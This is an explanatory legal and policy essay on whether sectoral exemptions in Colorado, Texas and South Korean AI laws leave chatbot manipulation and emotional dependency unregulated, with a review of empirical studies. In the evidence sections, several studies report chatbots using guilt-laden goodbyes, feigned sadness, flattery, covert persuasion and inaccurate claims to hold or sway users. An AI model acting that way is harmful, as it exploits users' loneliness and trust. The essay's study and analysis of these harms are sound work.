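# Do Sectoral Exemptions in AI Laws Leave Manipulation and Emotional Dependency Unregulated?

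## What is a sectoral exemption, and which risks are in question?

A sectoral exemption is a provision in an AI law that frees an organisation, a product or a use from some or all of the law's duties, on the ground that older law already governs it. These exemptions usually benefit hospitals, insurers, banks, schools and makers of medical devices. The older law and the agencies that enforce it make up a sectoral regime. Sectoral exemptions appear in general AI laws, which regulate AI across industries (the European Union's AI Act is the best known), and in chatbot laws, which regulate conversational AI specifically.

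Legislators have sensible reasons for sectoral exemptions. A hospital that answers to health regulators should not have to file the same paperwork twice or obey two agencies with conflicting demands, and a health inspector probably understands a hospital better than a state attorney general does. But these reasons justify an exemption only if the sectoral rules address the same harm as the AI law. Rules on a bank's lending and record-keeping, for example, do not by themselves constrain a chatbot that the bank's lonely customers talk to every night.

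### The same chatbot from four providers

Suppose a software company builds a chatbot that talks with people who feel low, remembers what they told it and messages them the next day. A hospital offers it to patients after discharge, a bank to customers in debt, and a school to its pupils. A start-up sells it to anyone with a phone, and the conversations could be identical in all four settings.

Two AI laws that Colorado passed in 2026 show how differently the law can treat the four offers. The main duties of both begin on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is a general AI law that regulates automated technology that materially influences a "consequential decision", meaning a decision on access to, or the terms of, things like jobs, credit, housing, insurance, education or health care. *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) is a chatbot law that covers AI systems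 that are open to the general public and mainly simulate human conversation.

The hospital faces the lightest requirements. It is a "covered entity" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which uses the term for health providers, health plans and clearinghouses. CHA's *AI in Health Care* (2026), an issue brief for the health sector, describes covered entities as generally exempt from Senate Bill 26-189, though the hospital must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. The chatbot law, as the House amended it in April 2026, also excludes any chatbot that a covered entity uses.

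Colorado's 2024 AI act, which Senate Bill 26-189 replaced, exempted financial institutions such as the bank if they were subject to substantially similar obligations and oversight. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*, a law firm's guide for the industry, calls that exemption murky and notes that the 2026 law drops it. The bank's chatbot may still fall outside the chatbot law, because the House text excludes software designed primarily for customer support. It is debatable, though, whether comforting people about their debts counts as customer support.

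The House text excludes a narrow educational tool only if it was not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotionally dependent interaction. A chatbot built to comfort pupils would be unlikely to qualify. The school might have a better argument that its chatbot falls outside the basic definition, because a service that only enrolled pupils can reach is arguably not open to the general public.

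That leaves the start-up, which has all the duties. According to the legislature's summary of the enacted law, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the start-up must estimate users' ages, disclose that the service is AI, follow a protocol when a user mentions suicide or self-harm, and report on that protocol every year. For users it knows to be minors, it may not offer points or rewards to encourage use, and it must take technically feasible measures against statements that simulate emotional dependence.

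### Manipulation, emotional dependency and behavioural drift

Manipulation is influence that works by deception, pressure or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving reasons. A chatbot that advises a user to sleep more because tiredness worsens low mood is giving a reason. By contrast, the sponsor's memo behind a New York law of October 2026 describes chatbots that pretend to be sad when young users put them aside, so that guilt keeps the users talking (cited in Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*).

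Emotional dependency is reliance on an AI for emotional support that a person finds hard to reduce and that harms them or displaces human contact. For example, a pupil is dependent if she has tried and failed to stop using a chatbot and no longer tells her parents anything. Heavy use alone is not dependency, so the term excludes someone who chats every evening but could stop tomorrow and still sees friends. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the state laws on companion chatbots, which are conversational AIs that can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user over time. According to the paper, many of these laws aim to prevent behavior such as a chatbot discouraging a minor from seeking help from adults.

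Manipulation and dependency often occur together, but either can occur alone. A chatbot can pressure a customer into a bad loan without creating any attachment, and it can create a strong attachment without tricking the user, simply by being patient and available at any hour. A ban on manipulation would therefore miss some cases of dependency, as would a sectoral rule against deceptive practices.

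Behavioural drift is a change in how a system behaves after release or during long use, caused by updates, new context or accumulated conversation. Suppose the hospital tests its chatbot in March and finds that it reliably sends distressed patients to a nurse. In June the developer replaces the underlying model, and the chatbot now tends to keep them talking. Drift can also happen without an update, as when the chatbot has picked up a patient's hopeless tone by their fortieth conversation. Drift is harmful only if the new behaviour is harmful. It belongs with the other two risks because many sectoral regimes approve a system only once, and that approval can miss both risks if they appear later.

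These risks differ from the two that most AI and data legislation targets, privacy breaches and discrimination in decisions. A privacy breach puts information in the wrong hands, but the start-up's chatbot could manipulate a user using only what the user has just typed, with perfect encryption and no disclosure to anyone. Discrimination in decisions means treating some people worse than others when allocating something such as a job or a loan. A chatbot that makes every user feel equally guilty does not discriminate, and it allocates nothing.

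Manipulation and emotional dependency are harder to separate from privacy risks than from discrimination. A chatbot's memory is a data practice, but it is also a large part of what makes the chatbot feel like a friend. The New York law restricts what a companion chatbot may do with things a child confided earlier, and Colorado's House text gives minors control over whether a chatbot retains past sessions to personalise later ones. Both rules look like privacy law, but they also work, at least partly, to limit attachment. A sectoral privacy duty may therefore be relevant to emotional dependency, depending on how it affects the chatbot's memory.

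### What HIPAA, GLBA, FERPA and device law govern

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) limits how covered entities and the contractors that handle patient data for them ("business associates") may use and disclose identifiable health information. It also requires them to secure the data, report breaches, and let patients see their records and request corrections. HIPAA usually doesn't cover a wellness app that someone downloads with no provider or insurer involved.

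The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA) requires financial institutions to explain what customer information they share, let customers opt out of some sharing with unaffiliated companies, and safeguard the data. It also prohibits one kind of deception, tricking a bank or its customer into handing over the customer's records.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) applies to schools and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education. It gives parents, and students once they turn 18 or enter college, the right to inspect education records, request corrections and control many disclosures.

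Under US medical device law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products that their makers intend for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and it asks for more evidence of safety and effectiveness for riskier products. Because regulation depends on intended use, a chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression may need FDA review when the same software marketed for companionship does not.

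Three of these four laws are thus mainly about records, but a hospital under a HIPAA-based exemption still has duties beyond privacy. A legislature that exempts "covered entities" uses HIPAA's definition to identify a group of organisations, and those organisations also answer to licensing boards, malpractice courts and others. Banks and schools are likewise subject to laws other than GLBA and FERPA.

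### Five forms of carve-out

The provisions people call "the health exemption" or "the bank exemption" take at least five forms, which differ in what a provider must show to qualify.

| Form | What it depends on | Example from Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-level exemption | What the organisation is, whatever its AI does | Senate Bill 26-189 exempts a HIPAA covered entity, except for employment decisions |
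| Product-level exemption | Whether another regulator oversees the product | Senate Bill 26-189 exempts medical devices under FDA oversight |
| Use-based exclusion | The system's function, written into the definition of what the law regulates | The House text of House Bill 26-1263 excludes chatbots designed primarily for customer service |
| Deemed compliance | Coverage by, or compliance with, a named older law | Senate Bill 26-189 treats insurers under the state's insurance-algorithm statute as compliant in their insurance business |
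| Conditional exemption | Whether the system lacks the risky feature | The House text of House Bill 26-1263 excludes school tools not designed for emotional companionship |

An entity-level exemption is the broadest of these, since the hospital qualifies whether its AI schedules appointments or comforts grieving people. It can also extend to suppliers: under Senate Bill 26-189, a business associate is exempt for services it provides to a covered entity. The company that built the chatbot may therefore be exempt when it serves the hospital but fully subject to the law when it sells the same software directly to the public. However, Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado’s Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted*, a law firm's update for health care clients, describes the 2026 health provisions as narrower than the blanket exemptions of 2024 and warns organisations against relying on their earlier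 analysis.

Deemed compliance is sometimes stricter than exemption. A creditor who sends the adverse-action notice required by federal credit law need not send a second one under Senate Bill 26-189, but only if the first also meets Colorado's requirements. An insurer counts as compliant just by being subject to the older statute, with no condition that it also meet the requirements of the new one. The older statute concerns unfair discrimination through data and algorithms, so it has little to do with an insurer's chatbot pressing a frightened customer to buy more cover.

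Conditional exemptions are the only form that makes the risk itself the criterion. The *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) nonetheless widened Colorado's in May 2026. It struck the words "narrowly tailored" from the school exclusion and added a similar exclusion for chatbot features inside other software, again provided that they are not designed to simulate companionship or encourage dependence. The word "designed" weakens this condition. It does not obviously cover a homework helper that a pupil comes to treat as a friend, though nobody intended that, or a tool that met the condition when the school bought it but later changed. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules in August to clarify both Colorado laws, and such rules could settle some borderline cases.

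### How to test for a gap

To find what an exemption leaves unregulated, we can compare two sets of duties for one provider and one offer. $A$ contains the duties that the AI law would impose on the provider without the exemption, and $S$ contains the duties that the sectoral regime already imposes. The gap that the exemption creates is $A \setminus S$, the duties in $A$ that are not in $S$.

If the chatbot law did not exclude the hospital, a hospital whose chatbot serves a fifteen-year-old patient would have to disclose that the chatbot is AI, refer suicidal patients to a crisis service and report yearly to the attorney general. It would also have to avoid reward schemes, take measures against simulated emotional dependence, and offer privacy controls. HIPAA already covers part of the privacy requirement. If no other law applied to the hospital, almost all the other duties would be gaps.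 But licensing rules, malpractice law and, where the chatbot is a medical device, FDA requirements also apply, and they may cover many of these duties.

A sectoral duty should count as matching a duty in an AI law only if it protects the same person against the same harm. A duty to keep a conversation confidential does not match a duty to stop that conversation from isolating a child, even though both concern the same transcript. Vaguer tests are harder to apply. Colorado's abandoned test for banks, for example, relied on "substantially similar" obligations, which leaves room for dispute about how similar they must be. The comparison also needs to be repeated for each AI law, because an exemption from one statute does not carry over to another. In 2026, Colorado legislators considered a third measure, *HB26-1139* (2026), on mental-health chatbots and AI in therapy.

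The subtraction can find only duties that the AI law itself contains. For the hospital under Senate Bill 26-189, the list $A$ consists of notices about automated decisions, an explanation within thirty days of an adverse outcome, correction of personal data, human review, and record-keeping. It also includes one duty relevant to drift, which requires developers to tell the organisations that use their systems about material updates. That duty applies only to systems that influence consequential decisions, and the statute excludes conversational tools that nobody markets for such decisions and whose terms of use forbid using them that way. None of the duties concerns manipulation or dependency. The exemption therefore does create a gap for the hospital's patients, but closing it would not regulate the chatbot they confide in.

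A legislature can therefore narrow an exemption that causes a gap, but it has to write a new duty where neither the AI law nor the sectoral regime covers the harm. The start-up's customers need a new duty, since the start-up has no exemption to narrow. Under Colorado's chatbot law, a 40-year-old customer will get a reminder that he is talking to AI and, if he mentions suicide, a referral to a crisis service. But the law's duty to take measures against simulated emotional dependence protects only minors.

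## What is the evidence that chatbots manipulate people or make them dependent?

Whether a legislature should narrow an exemption or write a new duty depends partly on whether, and how often, chatbots harm people through manipulation or dependency. Most of the good evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. It shows that a chatbot can cause modest attachment in ordinary adults within a month and shift opinions substantially in one conversation. The evidence is much weaker on severe dependency and on children.

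### Four weeks of daily ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 adults. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot) and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that does harm.

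On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

The result most relevant to dependency is that people who talked for longer finished lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on both dependence and problematic use. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, close to the minimum, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. The researchers adjusted for everyone's starting scores but did not assign how long people talked, so someone whose month was going badly for other reasons might have both talked more and ended up lonelier. Dependence was also low on average, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

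In the randomised comparisons, people who used the expressive voice became less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time, though this advantage faded among heavy users. Long conversations on impersonal topics were associated with more dependence than long conversations on topics people chose themselves. A rule that addresses dependency only in chatbots designed to be emotional could therefore miss some of it.

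### Does a warmer chatbot cause attachment?

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people, which Fang and colleagues did not. The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used a "steering vector", an adjustment to a model's internal activity that can be turned up or down. They made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, simulated emotion and claimed experiences of its own. They gave 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census, one version each for four weeks of short weekday conversations.

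People who used a warm version of the chatbot reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, on a 100-point scale, than people who used a cold one. They were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by a similar margin. Because participants were assigned to versions at random, it's reasonable to conclude that the warmth caused these differences. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more at the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues treat wanting something more while liking it less as an early sign of dependency, by analogy with addiction.

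By that measure, 23% of participants showed signs of dependency. This is not a rate of addiction, because the measure compares two trend lines, which will sometimes diverge by chance, and the people it counts may not have been harmed. The comparison between versions is more informative. About 4 more people in every 100 showed the pattern with a warm version than with a cold one, and the difference rose to about 9 in 100 when warm versions were combined with emotional topics. Other measures give very different results. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence on the survey team's own questionnaire.

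The warm versions lifted people's mood straight after a conversation, but over the month they had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that peak.

Memory had less effect than the New York and Colorado rules about it might suggest. Kirk and colleagues randomised whether the chatbot could see past chats, and found mostly no effect. Memory moved people 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend, compared with 14 points for warmth. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Feelings of closeness changed mainly with repeated exposure, whether or not the chatbot had personal information, although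 personalisation changed how people sought advice and shared information. Memory could matter more over years than over weeks, but a privacy duty that limits it may reduce dependency less than it seems to.

### A year with a companion chatbot

The evidence for longer periods is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Those who continued using it intensively spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. The associations with well-being were small. The researchers measured in-person contact only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot displaced friends or people who had lost friends turned to the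 chatbot.

An experiment on flattery suggests one way that displacement could happen. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who talked to a flattering chatbot felt almost as understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were also less satisfied with their real social contacts than people who talked to a neutral chatbot. When participants could choose between chatbots, 54.6% picked the flattering one.

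### Reduced loneliness and other benefits

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some studies find that chatbots reduce loneliness, some find more loneliness and dependence among heavy users, and some find no measurable effect. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier work led by De Freitas in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness, largely because people felt heard.

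These findings are compatible because people can feel better after a conversation, or for a week, while a minority of heavy users drift away from other people. A lonely patient just home from hospital may get real comfort from a chatbot at three in the morning, when nobody else is likely to be available. A rule that made every chatbot cold would take that comfort away. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports stronger evidence of benefit for structured therapy chatbots than for companion chatbots. It treats dependency as documented in some subgroups, with no estimate yet of how much chatbots cause across a population.

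*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people either to chat daily with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against the claim that chatbots are inherently addictive. But the researchers paid people to keep up the daily task, and 183 people are too few to reveal a harm that affects one user in a hundred.

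### Goodbyes that keep people talking

The clearest evidence of manipulation by commercial chatbots comes from how they respond when users try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages, said goodbye and recorded the reply. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure in 37% of cases overall, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. In many replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that it would suffer. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used emotional pressure.

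The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a purpose-built companion chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Some got a polite farewell, and others got one of five replies modelled on those the apps use. After the polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Begging them not to leave had a smaller effect, about 42 seconds. Curiosity explained the extra time and messages after the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five replies, but not why they stayed longer, and enjoyment explained neither. Most of those who kept writing said again that they wanted to go.

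This is good causal evidence, but only about a very short period. An extra minute and a half is not dependency, and nobody measured whether people came back more often. The "one more thing" reply is also a borderline case of manipulation, since any message that invites an answer will hold people longer than one that closes the conversation. Two other results still matter for regulation. The same reply worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't need an established relationship. When the researchers showed the messages to another 1,137 people, the clingy ones made them more inclined to quit the app and complain about it, but "one more thing" did not, so customers are unlikely to punish the most effective tactic.

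### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

Persuasion is broader than manipulation, because a chatbot can change someone's mind by giving good reasons. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The average persuasive setup moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

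What made models more persuasive was mainly how developers trained and instructed them:

- **Training after the initial build.** Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A selection system that picked the most persuasive of a dozen or more draft replies raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9.
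- **Instructions.** Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive.
- **Personal information.** Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

The persuasive conversations were dense with checkable claims, but the setups that persuaded best also tended to be less accurate. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive setups, compared with 16% on average. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because instructing a model to invent facts produced more of them without making it more persuasive. A customer who changes her mind after hearing ten claims, three of them false, has arguably been misled even if nobody intended to deceive her.

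*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India discussed public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model had a hidden goal, and in half of the AI conditions the researchers also told it to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the policy conversations, this instruction raised the share of replies containing such a tactic from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not significantly increase the number of people who changed their minds. Results in the health conversations were mixed, and without the instruction the model was worse than static information cards at strengthening people's existing views. A law that prohibits manipulative tactics would therefore cover different chatbots from one that prohibits harmful results.

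Telling people that they are talking to AI may not make them much harder to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that frontier models persuaded better than prepared human experts, and notes that research has not found that AI labels weaken a message. If so, the disclosure duty in Colorado's chatbot law does little to protect people from persuasion, though it may serve other purposes.

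All these experiments put people into persuasive conversations that ordinary users may never have. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general assistant and gave it to 3,160 registered voters. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical spread of opinion between people). A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

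People's views shifted little partly because the subject came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it. But even those who did shifted only a little, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

### Do the findings carry over to hospitals, banks and schools?

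None of these studies tested a chatbot that a hospital, bank or school ran for its own patients, customers or pupils. Some of the risks are probably smaller in those settings. Companion apps earn money from attention, but hospitals mostly don't, so they have little reason to add features that the review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* associates with dependence, such as abilities that unlock with frequent use. Flourish's clean record fits this explanation, though it is only one app, tested in 200 brief conversations.

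People can become attached to a chatbot that uses no manipulative tactics, so a provider's good intentions are less reassuring about attachment. Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of the British adults they surveyed had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and 68% of these had used general assistants such as ChatGPT. If a hospital or bank offers a general model under its own name, its chatbot could well keep the model's warm manner.

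Persuasion may carry over more strongly to banking and health chatbots. The covert assistant in the eight-week experiment rarely had a chance to persuade because people seldom talked about its subject. A bank's debt chatbot has that chance in every conversation because customers come to discuss money, which makes it more like the single conversation that moved opinions ten times as far. Trust could add to the effect. In the ChatGPT trial, people who trusted the chatbot more ended up more dependent on it, and patients plausibly trust their hospital more than they trust an app. However, that association came from exploratory analysis, and nobody has tested it in a clinic.

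Patients also differ from the people in the trials, who mostly came from the general adult population. The scoping review on mental health harms cites a survey of 283 people with mental health problems who reported overreliance, social withdrawal and attempts at control by companion chatbots. The survey shows that such experiences occur, but not how common they are or whether the chatbot caused them.

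Schools are the hardest case to judge because the experiments above recruited adults, and most research on adolescents consists of surveys and studies of online forums. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse were more dependent on AI, but it measured everything at one time, so it cannot show which came first. Colorado's duty to take measures against simulated emotional dependence covers only minors, although what causal evidence exists is mostly about adults. Caution about children is a good reason for that choice. Ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers assign fourteen-year-olds to a chatbot built to make them attached, so legislators will probably have to decide about schools without evidence from such an experiment.

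## Do general AI laws restrict manipulation and dependency in the first place?

General AI laws mostly don't restrict manipulation or emotional dependency. They mainly regulate decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or a hospital bed, while the harms in the experiments arose in conversation, from a clingy goodbye or weeks of warmth. Colorado, Texas and South Korea have each passed a general AI law that exempts some supervised sectors. Only the Texas law restricts manipulation, in a narrow form, and none of the three imposes a duty aimed at emotional dependency. The exemptions therefore remove less protection against these two harms than their breadth suggests.

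### What Colorado's law regulates

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026. It replaces a stricter 2024 act that never took effect. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the 2024 act would have imposed a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination on developers and on "deployers", the organisations that use a system. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programmes, carry out impact assessments and report discrimination to the attorney general. The 2026 law drops all of these duties. But even the 2024 duty of care covered only discrimination, not manipulation or dependency.

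Under the text that the Colorado General Assembly passed, a system falls under the 2026 law only if it meets three conditions:

1. It processes personal data and produces output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual.
2. The decision is consequential, a category that includes essential government services as well as things like loans, jobs and health care.
3. The output materially influences the decision. It must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome.

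The bank's debt chatbot meets all three conditions if it scores how likely a customer is to repay and the bank uses that score to grant or refuse a repayment plan. If it only talks to customers, it probably meets none of them, and the exclusion for conversational tools would probably also apply. That exclusion depends partly on having a policy against using the tool for consequential decisions, a requirement a companion app could meet by adding a sentence to its terms of service.

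Advertising, marketing and "differentiated product recommendations" are also excluded from consequential decisions, and these exclusions matter more for persuasion. When the bank's chatbot steers a worried customer towards a more expensive loan, the decision to grant the loan is consequential, but the steering probably isn't.

The law lists classroom personalisation among low-stakes or routine activities that do not materially influence access to an opportunity. It isn't entirely clear whether the law always excludes personalisation or only when it has no such influence. Software that decides which pupils enter an advanced class would probably still fall under the law. A tutor program that a pupil has come to rely on for comfort would not, because comforting her does not determine her access to education.

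Even when a system meets all three conditions, the most useful rights apply only after an "adverse outcome", which means a denial or reduction of a service, or terms that are materially worse than those offered to similar consumers and likely to limit access. If a lender's system persuades ten customers to take the same overpriced loan, none of them has a right under this law to an explanation or a human review, because the lender has denied them nothing and given them all the same terms.

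### What each Colorado exemption removes

| Who benefits | What they no longer have to do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA covered entities, and business associates for services to them | Provide documentation, keep records, give notices about decisions, and offer correction and human review | All duties for employment decisions, plus a general notice to patients and disclosures about financial assistance |
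| Medical devices under FDA oversight, and drug and device research under FDA oversight | The same duties as above | No duty specific to the device |
| Insurers and affiliates subject to Colorado's insurance-algorithm statute | All the law's duties, in the practice of insurance | All duties for employment decisions |
| Creditors that must send federal credit notices | Send a second notice, if the federal one also meets Colorado's requirements | The required content of the notice, and correction and human review |
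| Schools and colleges subject to FERPA | Set up separate processes for education decisions | The duties themselves, which schools can meet through their existing FERPA procedures |

Hospitals, insurers and device makers are exempt from the duties, while creditors and schools are excused only from duplicate paperwork. Banks have no general exemption, so they have all the duties except where their credit notices already satisfy them.

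The health exemption covers only health-care providers that operate from a location in Colorado. A teletherapy company that treats Colorado patients entirely from another state would therefore have duties that a Denver hospital does not.

Law firms disagree about whether the exemption has grown. Snell & Wilmer sees the 2026 provisions as narrower, while Ropes & Gray describes the 2024 act as exempting covered entities only in limited circumstances, such as when a provider was implementing AI-generated recommendations. Ropes & Gray's account of the scope seems more accurate, because the 2026 exemption covers the whole organisation whatever its AI does, except for employment decisions.

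The hospital may include its general notice to patients in other notices about their rights. A patient could receive it at admission and never connect it with the friendly messages she gets each evening after she goes home.

The exemption also means that the section giving the attorney general power to enforce the law doesn't apply. But another part of the bill makes any violation of the law a deceptive trade practice, so the attorney general can probably still enforce the patient notice requirement.

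The health and device exemptions also leave liability for discrimination in place. If a hospital's software disadvantages disabled patients, they can still sue under state anti-discrimination law, and the court divides fault between the hospital and the developer. Contract terms that shift liability for one party's own discrimination to the other are void. The law also preserves existing remedies under consumer protection and product liability law, which would probably help a patient manipulated by a chatbot more than any duty the exemptions remove.

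### What patients lose

The exemptions remove some protections, mainly against unexplained or mistaken decisions. Suppose a hospital uses software to choose which discharged patients get a place in a home-nursing programme, and the software ranks one patient too low because her record contains an error. Without the exemption, the hospital would have to tell her within thirty days what role the software played. She could then ask the hospital to correct the record and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. Under the exemption, she has none of these rights unless the decision concerns financial assistance.

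The hospital also loses information about the software. The developer would otherwise have to document the software's known limitations and harmful uses, explain how to monitor it and give notice of material updates. A developer that is the hospital's business associate has none of these duties for the services it provides to the hospital.

Some of these protections could help indirectly with manipulation or dependency. Developers and deployers must keep certain records for at least three years, and developers' records include version identifiers and changelogs. These records could help an injured patient prove which version of a system she was using. But the law doesn't cover a chatbot that only talks, so nobody would have to keep such records for it.

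The exemptions could matter more if Colorado later added a rule against manipulation. The health and device exemptions list the sections that do not apply, so hospitals would automatically be exempt if legislators put the new rule in one of those sections, but would have to comply if it went in a new section. Insurers would be exempt in their insurance business either way, because they count as complying with the entire part of the code that contains the law. Their exemption removes little protection against manipulation today, but it could keep a future rule from protecting policyholders.

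### Texas bans some manipulation, and banks are not exempt

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA) has a section headed "Manipulation of human behavior". It bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Texas Legislature's published code.

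Despite the heading, the ban depends on the intended outcome, not on how the system influences people. It would cover a chatbot that gave calm, accurate reasons for shoplifting if the developer intended to encourage shoplifting, but not one that lied to a widower to stop him cancelling his subscription. The companion apps that used guilt when users said goodbye in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues would not have violated it either, because the aim was to prolong conversations, not to cause self-harm or crime.

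The intent requirement excludes many of the more worrying cases. A chatbot may gradually start agreeing with a suicidal user's despair without its developer intending it. Enforcement is also fairly lenient. The attorney general must give a company sixty days to fix a violation before suing, and the law presumes that the company used reasonable care. A company can avoid liability if it discovers the violation through outside feedback or its own testing. Otherwise, the penalty for a violation that cannot be fixed is between $80,000 and $200,000.

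The bill seems not to have focused on emotional dependency. According to a Texas Legislature analysis, the problems witnesses raised with two committees were lost data privacy, bias and erroneous decisions that harm consumers.

Texas banks and insurers are subject to TRAIGA's manipulation ban. The act has provisions for both, but they apply only to "this section", the one on unlawful discrimination, and the manipulation ban is in a separate section. A federally insured bank counts as complying with the discrimination section if it complies with all federal and state banking laws. An insurer, or a developer whose AI system an insurer uses, falls outside that section when providing insurance services, provided that laws on unfair discrimination, competition or deceptive practices in insurance apply to the insurer.

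Nothing in the chapter authorises any agency except the Department of Insurance to regulate or oversee the business of insurance. But the attorney general has nearly exclusive power to enforce the chapter, and other state agencies can add sanctions only after a finding of violation and on the attorney general's recommendation. An insurer could therefore argue that nobody may enforce the manipulation ban against its chatbot. The attorney general could reply that punishing incitement to suicide is not regulating insurance, and a court would probably agree.

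Hospitals have no general exemption in TRAIGA. Anyone who uses AI to provide a health-care service must tell the patient so, by the date of first treatment except in an emergency. Among private businesses, this duty applies only to health care, so companion apps do not have it.

### South Korea's rule on equivalent measures

South Korea's AI Framework Act, also called the AI Basic Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its strictest duties for particular uses apply to "high-impact AI". CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas of high-impact AI, including energy, medical devices, hiring, loans and the assessment of school pupils. Companion chatbots are not on the list, though the government can add areas by decree.

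A companion app would still have transparency duties. Providers of generative AI must tell users in advance that a service runs on AI and label its output, with exceptions where the use of AI is obvious (Shin & Kim, *AI Basic Act Update*, 2026). But unlike the EU AI Act, the AI Basic Act prohibits no AI practices (Park, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, 2026).

Under the Act's deemed-compliance rule, Article 34(3) in Park's translation, a business is treated as having met the high-impact duties if it has taken equivalent measures, as specified by presidential decree. The final decree exempts digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the duties if their operators comply with the relevant sectoral laws. The Ministry of Science and ICT said in its November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of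 the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, that the exemptions were meant to prevent duplicate regulation. The government had consulted the financial, medical and nuclear regulators, but finance is not on Park's list of exempt sectors.

The statute's test is better than Colorado's test for insurers because it requires a business to have taken equivalent measures, not merely to be covered by an older law. Its value depends on how carefully the ministry compared the laws when it drew up the list of sectors. If the ministry compared only risk plans and paperwork, the exemption could still remove a protection that medical law does not provide.

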